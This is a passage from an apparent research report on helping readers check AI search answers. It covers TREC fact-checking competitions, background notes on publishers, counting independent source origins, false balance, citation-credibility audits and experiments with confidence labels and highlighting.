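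When the system finds nothing about a source, Zhang recommends leaving that out unless the missing information is itself important. One of the system's reports included a sentence saying that it had found nothing about who owned the website Distractify, how it was run or how reliable people thought it was. Such sentences rarely earned points in the evaluation.

That advice would be risky for notes on sources, though it may be good for a 250-word report. If some sources have notes and others don't, readers may assume that a source without one has passed a check. The note should distinguish between "we found no independent information about this publisher" and "we have not checked". The first helps a reader decide how much to rely on an unfamiliar journal.

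### How well software asks a fact-checker's questions

Two research competitions at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) have tested this kind of background research. At TREC, teams run their systems on the same tasks, and human assessors coordinated by a US government institute judge the results. The organizers of the first competition, Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, describe it in *Overview of the TREC 2024 Lateral Reading Track*.

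The 2024 competition used 50 news articles. For each article, systems had to write ten questions a reader should ask before trusting it, with the most important first. In a separate task, they had to find web pages that answered such questions.

The organizers' example was a *New York Times* column by Bret Stephens, who argued that mask mandates had not worked during the COVID-19 pandemic. They asked what Stephens's political leanings were, whether a scientist he relied on was an expert on masks, and whether Cochrane, a nonprofit that reviews medical research, was a reliable source. A reader who looked up the answers would probably learn that Stephens is a conservative and that the Cochrane study was inconclusive about whether efforts to encourage mask wearing had worked. The second fact matters more here, but a reader who asked only about the author would miss it.

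Assessors graded each question from −1 to 4. The score gave more weight to questions near the top of the list by dividing each grade by log₂(*p* + 1), where *p* is the question's position. The tenth question counted 29% as much as the first.

The second competition, in 2025, was called DRAGUN (Detection, Retrieval, and Augmented Generation for Understanding News). Systems again wrote ten ranked questions, but the main task was now to write a report of up to 250 words, with sources, on what a reader should know about an article. The reports gave no verdict on whether the article was true. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke explain in *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track* that the aim was to help readers judge for themselves.

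Three assessors independently researched each of the 30 articles, sometimes for several hours, before seeing what the systems had written. One of them then merged the results into a rubric, a list of up to ten questions with short answers. A question was worth 4 points if readers had to know the answer, 2 if it was good to know, and 1 if it was nice to know. The 30 rubrics contained 236 questions and 551 answers.

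| Task | What a score of 1 would require | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: write ten questions | Ten questions with the highest grade | 0.735 |
| 2024: find pages that answer a question | The best possible ranking of pages | 0.700 |
| 2025: write ten questions | Matching every question in the rubric | 0.354 |
| 2025: write a background report | Covering every answer in the rubric | 0.230 |

In 2024, assessors graded whether a question seemed helpful, while in 2025 they graded whether it matched something they had found important in their own research, so the drop between the two years doesn't mean that the systems got worse. A system could write questions that all seemed helpful and still score poorly in 2025 if they missed what the assessor had found important.

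Perplexity's Deep Research wrote the best questions in 2025. ChatGPT 5 Pro's equivalent scored 0.231, slightly below a free model running in the organizers' system. The organizers' system with GPT-4.1 wrote the best reports. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

Deciding what to look for was a bigger problem than finding pages, although some searches about organizations failed. In 2024, all but one system scored close to zero on a question about Live Nation's safety record at its events. The exception rewrote each question into ten searches, using details from the news article. A search for a publisher may need similar rewriting, especially if its name is common.

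### What the reports left out

The reports mostly failed by omission. Across all the entries, assessors made 15,428 comparisons between a report and a rubric answer. The report fully supported the answer in 5.0% of them, partly supported it in 7.8%, contradicted it in 0.8%, and didn't address it in 86.4%.

Some of the omissions came from five of the 28 entries, which often repeated their instructions instead of producing a report. Even if those five covered nothing, the other reports would still have missed about 83% of the answers.

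The organizers conclude that factual errors were not the main difficulty. But the reports covered so little that they had few chances to contradict the rubrics. They contradicted about 6% of the rubric answers they addressed (0.8 out of 13.6). That rate is worrying for a system that might describe thousands of publishers, though some of the contradictions may be due only to outdated sources. The systems had to use web pages collected before 2022, while the assessors researched on the live web in 2025. If a newspaper had changed owners in between, an accurate summary of the old pages would contradict the rubric.

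This also made full marks impossible in practice, since some answers weren't in the older collection. The word limit was a further obstacle, because rubrics contained 18 answers on average. The best report score of 0.230 therefore doesn't mean that the report was 23% as useful as it could have been.

The scoring didn't always reward the information a reader would most need about a source, either. For an article in The Verge, one 4-point question was "What is The Verge?" The rubric had three answers, each worth a third of the points. The first covered what the site is, where it is based and that Vox Media owns it. The other two came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, and covered its opinion of The Verge's politics and accuracy and its count of The Verge's failed fact checks. A report that correctly described the site and named its owner would earn only 1.33 points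 without the ratings.

Another rule removed questions that asked about two things at once. Software discarded a question about who funds the website Atlas Obscura and whether the funding affects its stories about where foods come from. A fact-checker would ask a very similar question about minimumwage.com. A system could avoid losing points by splitting such a question in two, but if it didn't, its low score wouldn't mean that it had overlooked the publisher's interests.

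### Mistaken identities and disputed ratings

An incorrect note about a publisher can do harm, and the simplest mistake is to describe the wrong organization. For example, the Employment Policies Institute shares its initials with the Economic Policy Institute, which supports a higher minimum wage, so a system that confused them would tell the reader nearly the opposite of the truth.

Even true notes go out of date, so each should show when the system last checked it. Mistakes are also likely to be common among the most damaging notes, those that warn of a hidden interest, because most publishers don't hide who is behind them. For example, a system might research 1,000 publishers, 50 of which have a hidden interest. If it finds 80% of those interests and wrongly attributes one to 2% of the other publishers, it will produce 40 correct warnings and 19 false ones, so almost a third will be wrong.

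A publisher that loses readers because of a false note might sue for defamation. Attributing the accusation to another website wouldn't always protect the AI company, since repeating a false statement can also be defamatory. Companies that fear lawsuits might write bland notes that repeat what publishers say about themselves, which would defeat the notes' purpose.

A reasonable compromise would be to state documented relationships and leave out guesses about motives. Readers can check the claim that a public relations firm created a group, but the judgment that the group publishes propaganda is much harder to defend. Because systems can reuse the notes, a company could afford to have a person check damaging ones before they appear, and give publishers a way to dispute them.

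Ratings of political bias or reliability are more open to dispute than ownership. A reader can confirm in a minute that Vox Media owns The Verge, but can't confirm in the same way that The Verge's politics are "left-center". A note that includes such a rating should name whoever made it.

Facts can also seem partisan because of their source. The assessors' instructions included a sample rubric for an article by Steve Milloy, who argued that the media had wrongly blamed climate change for Canadian wildfires. According to one answer, which cited Wikipedia and the left-leaning magazine *Mother Jones*, he had "close and long-standing financial ties to oil companies". A conservative reader might dismiss both sources, but would find it harder to dismiss a company's own list of payments.

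Someone also has to decide which facts about a source to include. The same rubric gave 4 points for knowing what the US Environmental Protection Agency is, but only 2 for knowing that Milloy was affiliated with a legal institute that coal companies had helped to fund. The coal money seems more important for judging his article.

People who research the same article often want to know different things. Zhang compared the lists of questions that assessors and AI systems wrote in 2024 by dividing the number of words two lists shared by the total number of different words in them. The average was 0.165 for two assessors, 0.169 for an assessor and a system, and 0.210 for two systems. The systems' lists therefore resembled the assessors' lists about as much as the assessors' lists resembled each other. The measure ignores meaning, so two people could ask the same question in different words and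 seem to disagree. Still, failing to match one rubric may be partly a difference of opinion.

A company that writes the notes could make these choices without readers noticing, and it may have business deals with some publishers and legal disputes with others. If it published its rules for what goes into a note and applied them to every source, outsiders could at least look for favoritism.

### Whether notes and labels change what readers think

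In the competitions, assessors compared reports with rubrics, but no reader used a report to decide whether to trust an article. Alwasiak and colleagues acknowledge that user studies are still needed to test whether technical improvements lead to better judgments.

Zhang's small study with readers was only about asking questions. Sixteen people, mostly university students, read three news articles and wrote down what they would need to know to judge each one. They then watched a seven-minute video about lateral reading and did the same with three more articles.

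| Type of question | Before the video | After the video |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a source is credible or biased | 23 | 105 |
| Where to find the original evidence | 14 | 42 |
| What other people or outlets say | 4 | 21 |

This is a large change for seven minutes of teaching, but the study had no comparison group that skipped the video. People may have written more in the second half because they had got used to the task, and they could imitate the sample questions in the video. They also didn't have to look up any answers or judge the articles afterwards. The result suggests that readers can quickly learn what to ask, but not that they will find the answer or use it well.

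Thirteen of Zhang's 16 participants asked at least one question about a source's credibility before they had seen the video. The Stanford students who judged the pediatricians' websites hardly ever investigated the publisher. Zhang's participants had instructions to write questions, which may explain the difference. The contrast supports the idea that readers care who is behind a source once something makes them think about it.

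Labels that rate a source's credibility are a shorter alternative to notes. The closest evidence comes from labels that fact-checkers attach to individual stories rather than to sources. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reviews this research. Warning labels usually reduce people's belief in false stories and their willingness to share them, though sometimes only modestly. Labels tend to work better when they include details or reasons, which favors a note explaining a publisher's interest over a colored badge.

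According to the same research, wrong labels can reduce trust in accurate stories, and people may take the absence of a label as a sign that a false story is true. Both problems could be worse for labels on sources, because a label on a website applies to everything it publishes, whether true or false. If seven in ten articles on a poorly rated site are true, a reader who rejects them all will make more mistakes than one who accepts them all.

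A note about a source's particular interest is easier to apply sensibly than a low overall rating, because it shows which claims need care. Knowing about the firm behind minimumwage.com gives readers a reason to be careful with the site's claims about wages, but would matter less if the site correctly reported the date of an election.

### Checking for readers or helping them check

An AI could go further than a background note and give its own verdict on the claim. This would reach readers who never check anything, and in experiments such verdicts have changed what people believe. It is less clear whether they make people better at judging the next claim.

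In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested this at the MIT Media Lab with 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items on their own.

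People were an average of 21 percentage points more accurate when they used the chatbot. But when they judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they did worse on fake items.

Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation. The evidence for harm is weaker than it appears from the figures because no comparison group did the same tasks without the chatbot. People judged the new items at the end of each 40-minute session, and may have been tired or bored by the third session. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, didn't fall significantly over the four weeks. The estimated drop was 6.8 points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7.

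The conclusion that people didn't learn much has better support, since a month of practice brought no lasting improvement. The study's design may also have encouraged them to depend on the chatbot. Before the study, the researchers removed the items the chatbot misclassified, so participants had little reason to question its verdicts.

The way a chatbot helps might matter. People whose chatbot had asked guiding questions tended to be more accurate before using it, and those whose chatbot had given away the answer at the start tended to be less accurate. But the chatbot adapted its replies to what people told it, so it may have used different strategies with those who were already good at the task. The researchers also looked at many strategies, and some would probably show a connection with accuracy by chance.

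Results from other research are mixed, even for the headlines that the AI checks. He and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues in which ChatGPT's fact checks did "not necessarily enhance" people's ability to tell accurate headlines from inaccurate ones.

In their experiments, He and colleagues had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines before and after asking a chatbot about them. The researchers gave the chatbot a left-leaning or right-leaning persona and restricted its searches to news outlets on that side. Participants used both versions in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

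The fact checks generally reduced trust in false headlines and increased it in true ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the user's. This difference mattered mainly for true headlines far from the user's views, where a chatbot from the other side increased trust less.

This suggests that readers won't automatically dismiss background information from an AI whose politics they dislike. But people also changed their trust when the chatbot was wrong or couldn't reach a conclusion. A mistaken verdict can therefore mislead people who would have been right without it, and a company that controls which outlets an AI may search has considerable influence over the AI's users.

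The chatbot also marked each citation with a blue badge for a left-leaning outlet or a red one for a right-leaning outlet, and users could hover over the citation to see a summary of the article. The badges didn't stop people from following incorrect fact checks. Since everyone saw them, the experiments can't show whether people would have done worse without them.

A background note is a compromise between a verdict and a bare link. The system does the searching, which most readers would skip, but leaves them to decide what the publisher's interest means for the claim. The choice of facts can still push readers toward a conclusion, and a false note could mislead them as easily as a false verdict. But a note about who created a website makes one specific statement, which a reader can check against a source passage in a few seconds. A verdict on whether higher wages reduce employment is harder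 to check because it may depend on dozens of studies.

Readers who always receive such notes might stop asking who is behind a source, and then be less prepared when a website or chatbot doesn't tell them. This would be a loss for fact-checkers and students who have learned lateral reading, but most readers have less to lose because they seldom ask now. A system could also show the search that produced the note, so that anyone who wanted to repeat it would see that it began with the publisher's name, not the claim about wages.

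## Choosing independent sources and showing disagreement

Even when an answer identifies who is behind each source, readers may not be able to tell whether the sources reached the same conclusion separately or copied it from one another. If ten newspapers print a company's press release, an answer that cites all ten is still relying only on the company's word.

### Counting origins instead of pages

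Two sources are independent on a claim if neither took it from the other and they didn't both take it from a third source. Two gardening blogs that both got their figure for coffee grounds from the *Garden Trials Review* aren't independent on that figure, even if neither blogger has read the other's blog. Independence also depends on the claim. Two reporters at the same press conference are independent sources on what the researchers announced, but not on whether coffee grounds work.

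Agreement between independent sources is strong evidence because it is unlikely if the claim is false. Suppose a trial finds an effect 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't. One positive trial then multiplies the odds by four, so a reader who started at 50% should now be 80% sure. Three independent positive trials multiply the odds by 64, so the same reader should be more than 98% sure. If ten websites report the same positive trial, the reader should still be only 80% sure, because the repeated reports add no new evidence.

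The effective number of sources describes how far a list of citations depends on a few origins. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of the citations that trace back to each origin, it is

1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

Suppose an answer has ten citations: eight from one origin and one from each of two others. The squared shares are 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01, which sum to 0.66, so the effective number of origins is 1 / 0.66, or about 1.5. The 0.66 is also the chance that two citations drawn at random (with the same one allowed twice) share an origin. For ten citations, the effective number ranges from 1, when all share an origin, to 10, when each has a different one.

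A low score is a warning about the list, but it doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. If ten more blogs copied the most popular origin, the score would fall from 1.5 to 1.2, although the three origins would be just as convincing as before. An answer should therefore also give a simple count of the origins. Neither number shows whether the origins are reliable or whether they agree. In the version of the slug example where two colleges contradict the *Review* and a dozen blogs repeat it, the fifteen pages have an effective number of 1.3 and three origins, but two of those origins contradict the claim.

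Counting independent sources is easy once someone has traced every citation to its origin, but the tracing is hard. Software would have to find the relevant passage on each page, follow any link or credit to that page's own source, and repeat this until it reached someone who had observed or measured what the claim describes. Many pages give no credit. In those cases, a shared mistake is a good clue that two pages have a common source, because two authors are unlikely to misspell the same name independently, but a shared correct figure proves little. Rewriting by AI can remove even the shared wording that would suggest a common source, and some chains of citations end at a paywall or a deleted page.

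Small tracing errors also change the result a lot. If the software wrongly splits the eight related citations into two groups of four, the effective number rises from 1.5 to 2.9. A reader would learn more from a statement such as "Eight of these ten pages rely on one trial, and we could not trace the other two" than from a precise-looking score.

### Which websites AI answers cite

The large audits of AI answers count cited websites, which are much easier to count than the origins of the information. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found no cited websites to count in 82% of Grok's responses and 38% of Gemini's.

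Answers that cite websites rely heavily on a few of them. The AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected in spring 2026 cited 7,479 websites, but 100 received 57% of the citations. YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook and Instagram were cited most often. In *Synthetic Sources*, the 25 most cited websites received between 16% (Copilot) and 32% (Perplexity) of the citations.

On the pages that Xu and colleagues collected, the 100 most common websites accounted for 72% of the ordinary results, so those results were more concentrated than the overviews' citations. Earlier audits of news search, which *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reviews, also found that a few popular outlets dominated, so AI didn't create this concentration. Concentration isn't always bad, since a system that answers many questions about unemployment should keep citing the national statistics office.

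*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited Wikipedia most often, while DeepSeek most often cited the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. The publishing platform Baijiahao appeared only in Wenxin's answers, and the Chinese company Baidu owns both. People who check one chatbot against another may therefore see quite different links, but different websites can still take their information from the same source.

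The sources cited in AI answers also differ from the ordinary search results for the same question. About 30% of the websites cited in the overviews that Xu and colleagues studied did not appear on the first page of results. In the health audit by Agnoli and colleagues, the overviews left out 56% of the pages that Google ranked in its top five.

### How credible the cited websites are

Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 using a dataset that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. The overviews look better or worse than the ordinary results depending on how far down the page the comparison goes.

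| Ordinary results included | Average for ordinary results | Average for the overview's sources |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| First three links | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| First ten links | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Whole first page | 0.618 | 0.728 |

The overviews do much better than the whole results page partly because half of the page's links went to social media, video and forum sites, compared with 14% of the overviews' citations. But a reader who opens only the first result or two would, on average, reach slightly more credible websites than the overview cites. The health audit fits this pattern. Compared with the top five results, the overviews cited commercial health publishers more often and government health services and academic medical centers less often.

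Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, tested harder material. They put 100 fact-checked claims, on subjects such as climate change and the war in Ukraine, to four assistants, phrasing each claim's prompt in six ways. Half of the prompts were written as if by a fact-checker and half as if by someone who believed the claim.

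| Assistant | Sources per answer | Credible sources | Low-credibility sources | Answers citing disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

Citing more pages gives a system more chances to include a bad one. Only one in fifty of GPT-5's rated sources had low credibility, but with 20 sources per answer, about one answer in seven cited a disinformation site. Results could be worse for everyday questions, because every claim in this test came from a fact-checker's article, so the assistants had good pages to find. Nearly 90% of ChatGPT's answers cited at least one fact-checking site.

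On the war in Ukraine, the assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources, and roughly three-quarters had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. Vykopal and colleagues warn that propagandists deliberately flood the web to influence what AI systems find. If a system counts a claim's independent origins rather than the websites repeating it, extra websites don't make the claim look better supported.

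A newer study suggests that a system can choose well-rated websites but draw on relatively few of them. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave three models real questions that people had asked chatbots. For factual questions, 77% of the informational sources that GPT-5.4 retrieved were highly credible, compared with 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But GPT-5.4 used only 802 websites in total, while Gemini used 4,950 and Claude 5,844.

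Ceron and colleagues also measured how evenly each model spread its retrievals across websites, from 0 to 1 (perfectly even). GPT-5.4 again scored lowest, at 0.87, compared with about 0.90 for the other two. These scores pool thousands of answers, so they don't show whether any single answer has varied sources. A model that used only one website per answer, but a different one each time, would score 1 without corroborating any claim with a second source.

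The credibility ratings have gaps too. Vykopal's and Ceron's teams both relied mainly on Media Bias/Fact Check, the site that rated The Verge in the earlier example. Vykopal and colleagues left out websites it hadn't rated, and Ceron and colleagues note that it covers only Western sources. Xu's dataset had scores for about 60% of the overviews' citations. A local newspaper or a specialist society may therefore not count at all. Each rated website also gets a single score for everything it publishes. Because the ratings treat each website separately, an answer citing ten respected newspapers that printed the same news agency's mistake would appear to have excellent sources.

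### Whether varied sources change what readers believe

A one-sided AI answer can influence readers. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages on publicly debated topics, and their attitudes moved toward whichever side the AI summary took. A balanced answer may not give readers balanced views, though, because readers also choose what to ask.

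In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 Americans research a controversial policy, such as canceling student debt, with an ordinary search engine, a chatbot, or a chatbot that linked to its sources. All three drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents. For each person, the researchers took the share of queries that leaned toward the person's existing view and subtracted the share that leaned against it. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15 with the chatbot and 16 with the chatbot that had links.

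Afterwards, everyone read two new articles, one on each side. Chatbot users favored the article they already agreed with by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for search engine users. But the chatbot users' attitudes to the policy hardly changed, and their essays were no more one-sided. The chatbot may have affected how people reacted to new arguments, though with about 38 people per group, the size of the effect is uncertain. Adding links to the sources made no difference.

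In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues made some chatbots favor the user's view and others oppose it. With a favorable chatbot, the lean in people's queries rose to 43 points, compared with 16 for a neutral one. An opposing chatbot didn't significantly reduce the lean. People wrote somewhat more balanced essays after using the opposing chatbot, but the result was borderline. People noticed when a chatbot was biased against them, but didn't rate the favorable one as significantly more biased than the neutral one, so readers may not realize they need a second opinion.

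In 21 studies, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* that people's search terms tended to reflect what they already believed, even though few said they were looking for confirmation. Doing a second search didn't help people update their beliefs. Asking them beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search helped a little, but changing what the system returned worked better.

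In one of these studies, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Half got an answer designed to be as relevant as possible, and half got one that covered several perspectives, with both limited to about 250 words. The broader answers left people with noticeably more positive beliefs about aging. People rated them just as useful and relevant, so designers needn't assume that breadth will make an answer seem less relevant.

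The two sets of findings are compatible. Sharma's opposing chatbot argued against people on divisive policies, while Leung and Urminsky offered several views on a deliberately nonpartisan subject. They expect broader results to have less effect on topics where people actively resist changing their minds.

But none of these experiments shows that varied sources make people more accurate. The researchers measured whether beliefs changed, and most of the questions had no agreed answer to check those beliefs against. They also didn't compare showing opposing sources side by side with blending them into a single text. That comparison would be worth making, using questions with known answers, including some where the minority view is wrong.

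### Real disagreement and false balance

Showing several views prevents an AI from hiding a dispute behind a phrase like "results vary". But it can also create false balance, which means presenting a fringe view as though it had as much support as a well-established one. An answer headed "Pediatricians disagree" could put the American College of Pediatricians in one column and the American Academy of Pediatrics in the other. Even if every citation were accurate, readers would not know that the Academy is more than a hundred times the size of the College.

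In Biz New Orleans' *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias*, Leung acknowledges that broader results could expose people to more inaccurate content and calls for research into when this would happen. But leaving out minority views is also risky, because they are sometimes right and readers can't object to the exclusion of a view they never saw.

Part of the solution is to work out why the sources differ. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the search results for 458 questions into five categories and proposes a response to each.

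| How the sources relate | Example question | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | When did the Titanic set sail? | State the answer plainly |
| They answer different parts of the question | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine them without presenting a debate |
| They disagree | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Summarize the competing views neutrally |
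| Some are out of date | How many countries recognize same-sex marriage? | Use the most recent |
| Some are wrong | When did a television season come out? | Leave out the wrong ones |

Only one of these five situations calls for presenting opposing views, and models handled it worst. Gemini 2.5 Flash, using its reasoning mode, responded appropriately to 36% of the questions where sources disagreed. When it failed, it gave a single view or strongly favored one. When it was asked to classify the disagreement before writing, its score on these questions rose to 73%. But its score fell from 78% to 75% on questions where the sources agreed. A common mistake there was to express doubt that the sources didn't justify.

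Looking for disagreement can therefore create some false balance, though the fall is only about six questions out of 161 and could be due to chance. If it is real, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, classifying first does more good than harm when sources disagree on more than about 9% of questions (3.7 / (3.7 + 37.1), the loss divided by the sum of loss and gain). These models are more than a year old, so newer ones may make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

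The classification doesn't settle which views deserve to be in the debate. Cattan and colleagues want answers to present all the "authoritative perspectives", but supporters of a fringe view will usually call it authoritative. Counting pages would favor whoever publishes most. Counting members is better in the pediatricians' case, but most members of a large organization have never studied bullying. On a factual question, a view should get space according to the evidence its supporters have gathered themselves. A single careful trial that contradicts five others deserves a sentence, while a hundred websites repeating an assertion add no evidence.

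Some readers will have already come across the fringe view, and if the answer omits it, they may think the AI missed it or is hiding it. In that case, the AI can mention the view and explain what is wrong with it.

### Writing an answer that shows who agrees

The coffee-grounds answer could look like this, with invented details about how long the trials lasted:

> Rings of coffee grounds probably don't protect seedlings. Two agricultural colleges ran separate trials and found no difference between ringed and bare beds. An earlier trial, in *Garden Trials Review*, found that ringed beds lost half as many seedlings, but it lasted one dry week, while the college trials lasted all season. Twelve gardening blogs recommend coffee grounds, all on the basis of that earlier trial.

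This answer takes about 14 seconds to read. It shows which sources agree, counts the twelve blogs as one source because they all depend on the same trial, and gives a reason to trust the colleges more. It also shows how the trials differed, so a gardener expecting a dry week might still think coffee grounds are worth trying. If no source suggests that the weather explains the different results, the answer should label that explanation as the AI's own inference.

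Facts such as a trial's length, the number of beds or who paid for it are more useful here than a label like "strong evidence", because readers can check them against a source passage. They also rely less on the AI's judgment, which is a weak point. In the CJR article on how people get news from AI, Nick Hagar says a model doesn't really distinguish between levels of expertise and "flattens everything into just one equal plane".

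An answer should make clear when a dispute is partly about values. Two economists might agree that a higher minimum wage would eliminate some jobs and raise pay for everyone else, and still disagree about whether to introduce it. More trials or better sources wouldn't settle that disagreement, so the answer shouldn't weigh the two positions by their evidence. It can report the agreed effects once and then explain what each side cares about most.

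### Listing the sources the AI didn't use

A reader of an AI answer can't practice click restraint as fact-checkers do, because the AI has already chosen which results to use. Google's ordinary search results, below the AI overview, partly make up for this limitation, but a chatbot's answer may have no such list.

*From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating a model's citations as a complete record of its search, and cites research by Strauss and colleagues that distinguishes the pages a model apparently visited from those it cited. Models also find many pages they never open, as in the tests by Walters and colleagues. A useful list would therefore separate the pages the AI cited, the pages it opened but didn't cite, and the pages it found but never opened.

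Even a one-line summary could help. In the PayPal example, "18 pages found, 0 opened, 1 cited" would have shown readers that the AI had named the chief executive without reading anything. Readers who opened the full list could scan the publishers and dates, and might spot a more recent article. Grouping pages by origin would keep the list short. In the slug example, the *Review* and the dozen pages that followed it would take up one line.

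*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), a study of people searching for live events, offers some indirect support. People who could only chat didn't see which kinds of event were available, so they tended to find only what they already had in mind. People who had both the chat and an ordinary filter did about as well as those with only the filter. A list of unused sources might similarly show readers what they hadn't thought to ask about, though choosing an event is quite different from weighing evidence.

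Many pages go unused for good reasons, and listing spam and propaganda would give them publicity they wouldn't otherwise get. The system could remove known disinformation sites from the list and state how many it removed. It should also build the list from its own records of what it searched for and opened. If it asked the model afterwards why it had ignored a page, the model could invent a plausible reason, which the reader would also have to check.

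## Confidence signals and deliberate friction

Source passages, notes on publishers and lists of unused pages make checking quicker, but readers still have to decide which answers to check. A chatbot could help by showing a confidence signal, which is a label, number, highlight or phrase that conveys the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. It could also add friction, a step meant to make readers pause or think before they accept an answer.

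### Labels, percentages and source icons

Alongside their survey, Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw a picture of one chatbot conversation on a phone. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. One recommended watering the snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day when the correct dose was 100 mg.

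The researchers compared six displays:

- no signal
- a small label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage (85% or 30%)
- source icons
- source icons with a sentence, such as one stating that plant experts agreed or that few sources gave the same instructions

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and that of wrong answers at 3.63, so they could barely tell them apart. Accuracy ratings didn't differ significantly between any two types of display, though people trusted answers with small labels or source icons slightly more than those with percentages. These differences in trust disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. People's first impressions are the more important result, however, because real chatbots don't go on to reveal whether an answer was right,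 and people who already know that an answer is wrong don't need a label.

Readers' first impressions of accuracy depended about as much on the confidence level shown as on whether the answer was right. On average, they rated answers marked high confidence 3.77 for accuracy and those marked low confidence 3.62. The effect was similar for right and wrong answers, so on these averages a wrong answer marked high confidence would seem about as accurate as a right answer marked low confidence. An unreliable signal can therefore cancel out what little ability readers have to spot errors.

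People who had seen a high-confidence signal also lost more trust after learning the truth. Warren and colleagues suggest that signals should err on the side of caution. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes research with a similar result for human speakers, who are persuasive when they sound confident but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong. This gives companies only a weak reason to avoid overconfident chatbots, because readers who seldom check answers will miss most errors.

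The participants saw still images, so they couldn't open the sources or find out what a label meant. They also didn't have to act on the answer, so the experiment shows how signals affect impressions but not whether they lead people to check.

A label can even discourage checking if readers misunderstand it. Some of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked, and said, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

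### Highlighting doubtful words and steps

A single confidence label on a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Software can instead highlight individual words by their uncertainty score, 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the word when generating it. But this score measures uncertainty about the wording, which can differ from uncertainty about the facts. A model might give "big" and "large" a probability of 50% each, even though both words describe the same size. It might also give a probability of nearly 100% to a false name that appears on many websites.

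In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested highlighting with 192 US adults who had at least an undergraduate degree. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with help from prewritten AI answers, half of which were wrong. They could open links or search Google. One group saw no signal, another saw a score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step in the argument, and the fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

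| Signal | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% without a signal). The increase was about six points for both right and wrong answers, so highlighting didn't help people tell them apart. Perhaps people assumed the unmarked words had passed a check. The gap between how often people agreed with right and wrong answers was smallest with a single score, but the differences in this gap weren't statistically significant. None of the signals significantly changed how many questions people got right.

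Scores for each step reduced checking. People clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a signal, and searched the web less often. They checked less even though they were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores seemed informative enough for people to judge the answer without outside evidence. But the AI had produced the scores itself, so people were relying on its assessment of its own answer.

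An earlier experiment found that highlighting made people more cautious. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two difficult reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate the contents of jars in two pictures. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. On the reasoning questions, highlighting made them significantly better at resisting wrong advice. They also followed right advice less often, though that drop wasn't significant. On the jar questions, highlighting significantly reduced how often people fully adopted good advice.

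The two experiments differed in several ways. In the earlier one, for example, people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Together, the experiments suggest that highlighting can move people toward or away from an answer without reliably improving their decisions.

Highlighting might work better if it marked the parts most likely to need correcting. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which programmers worked faster when software highlighted code that was likely to need editing. An AI answer could similarly highlight claims that the cited page doesn't support.

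### When the chatbot says it isn't sure

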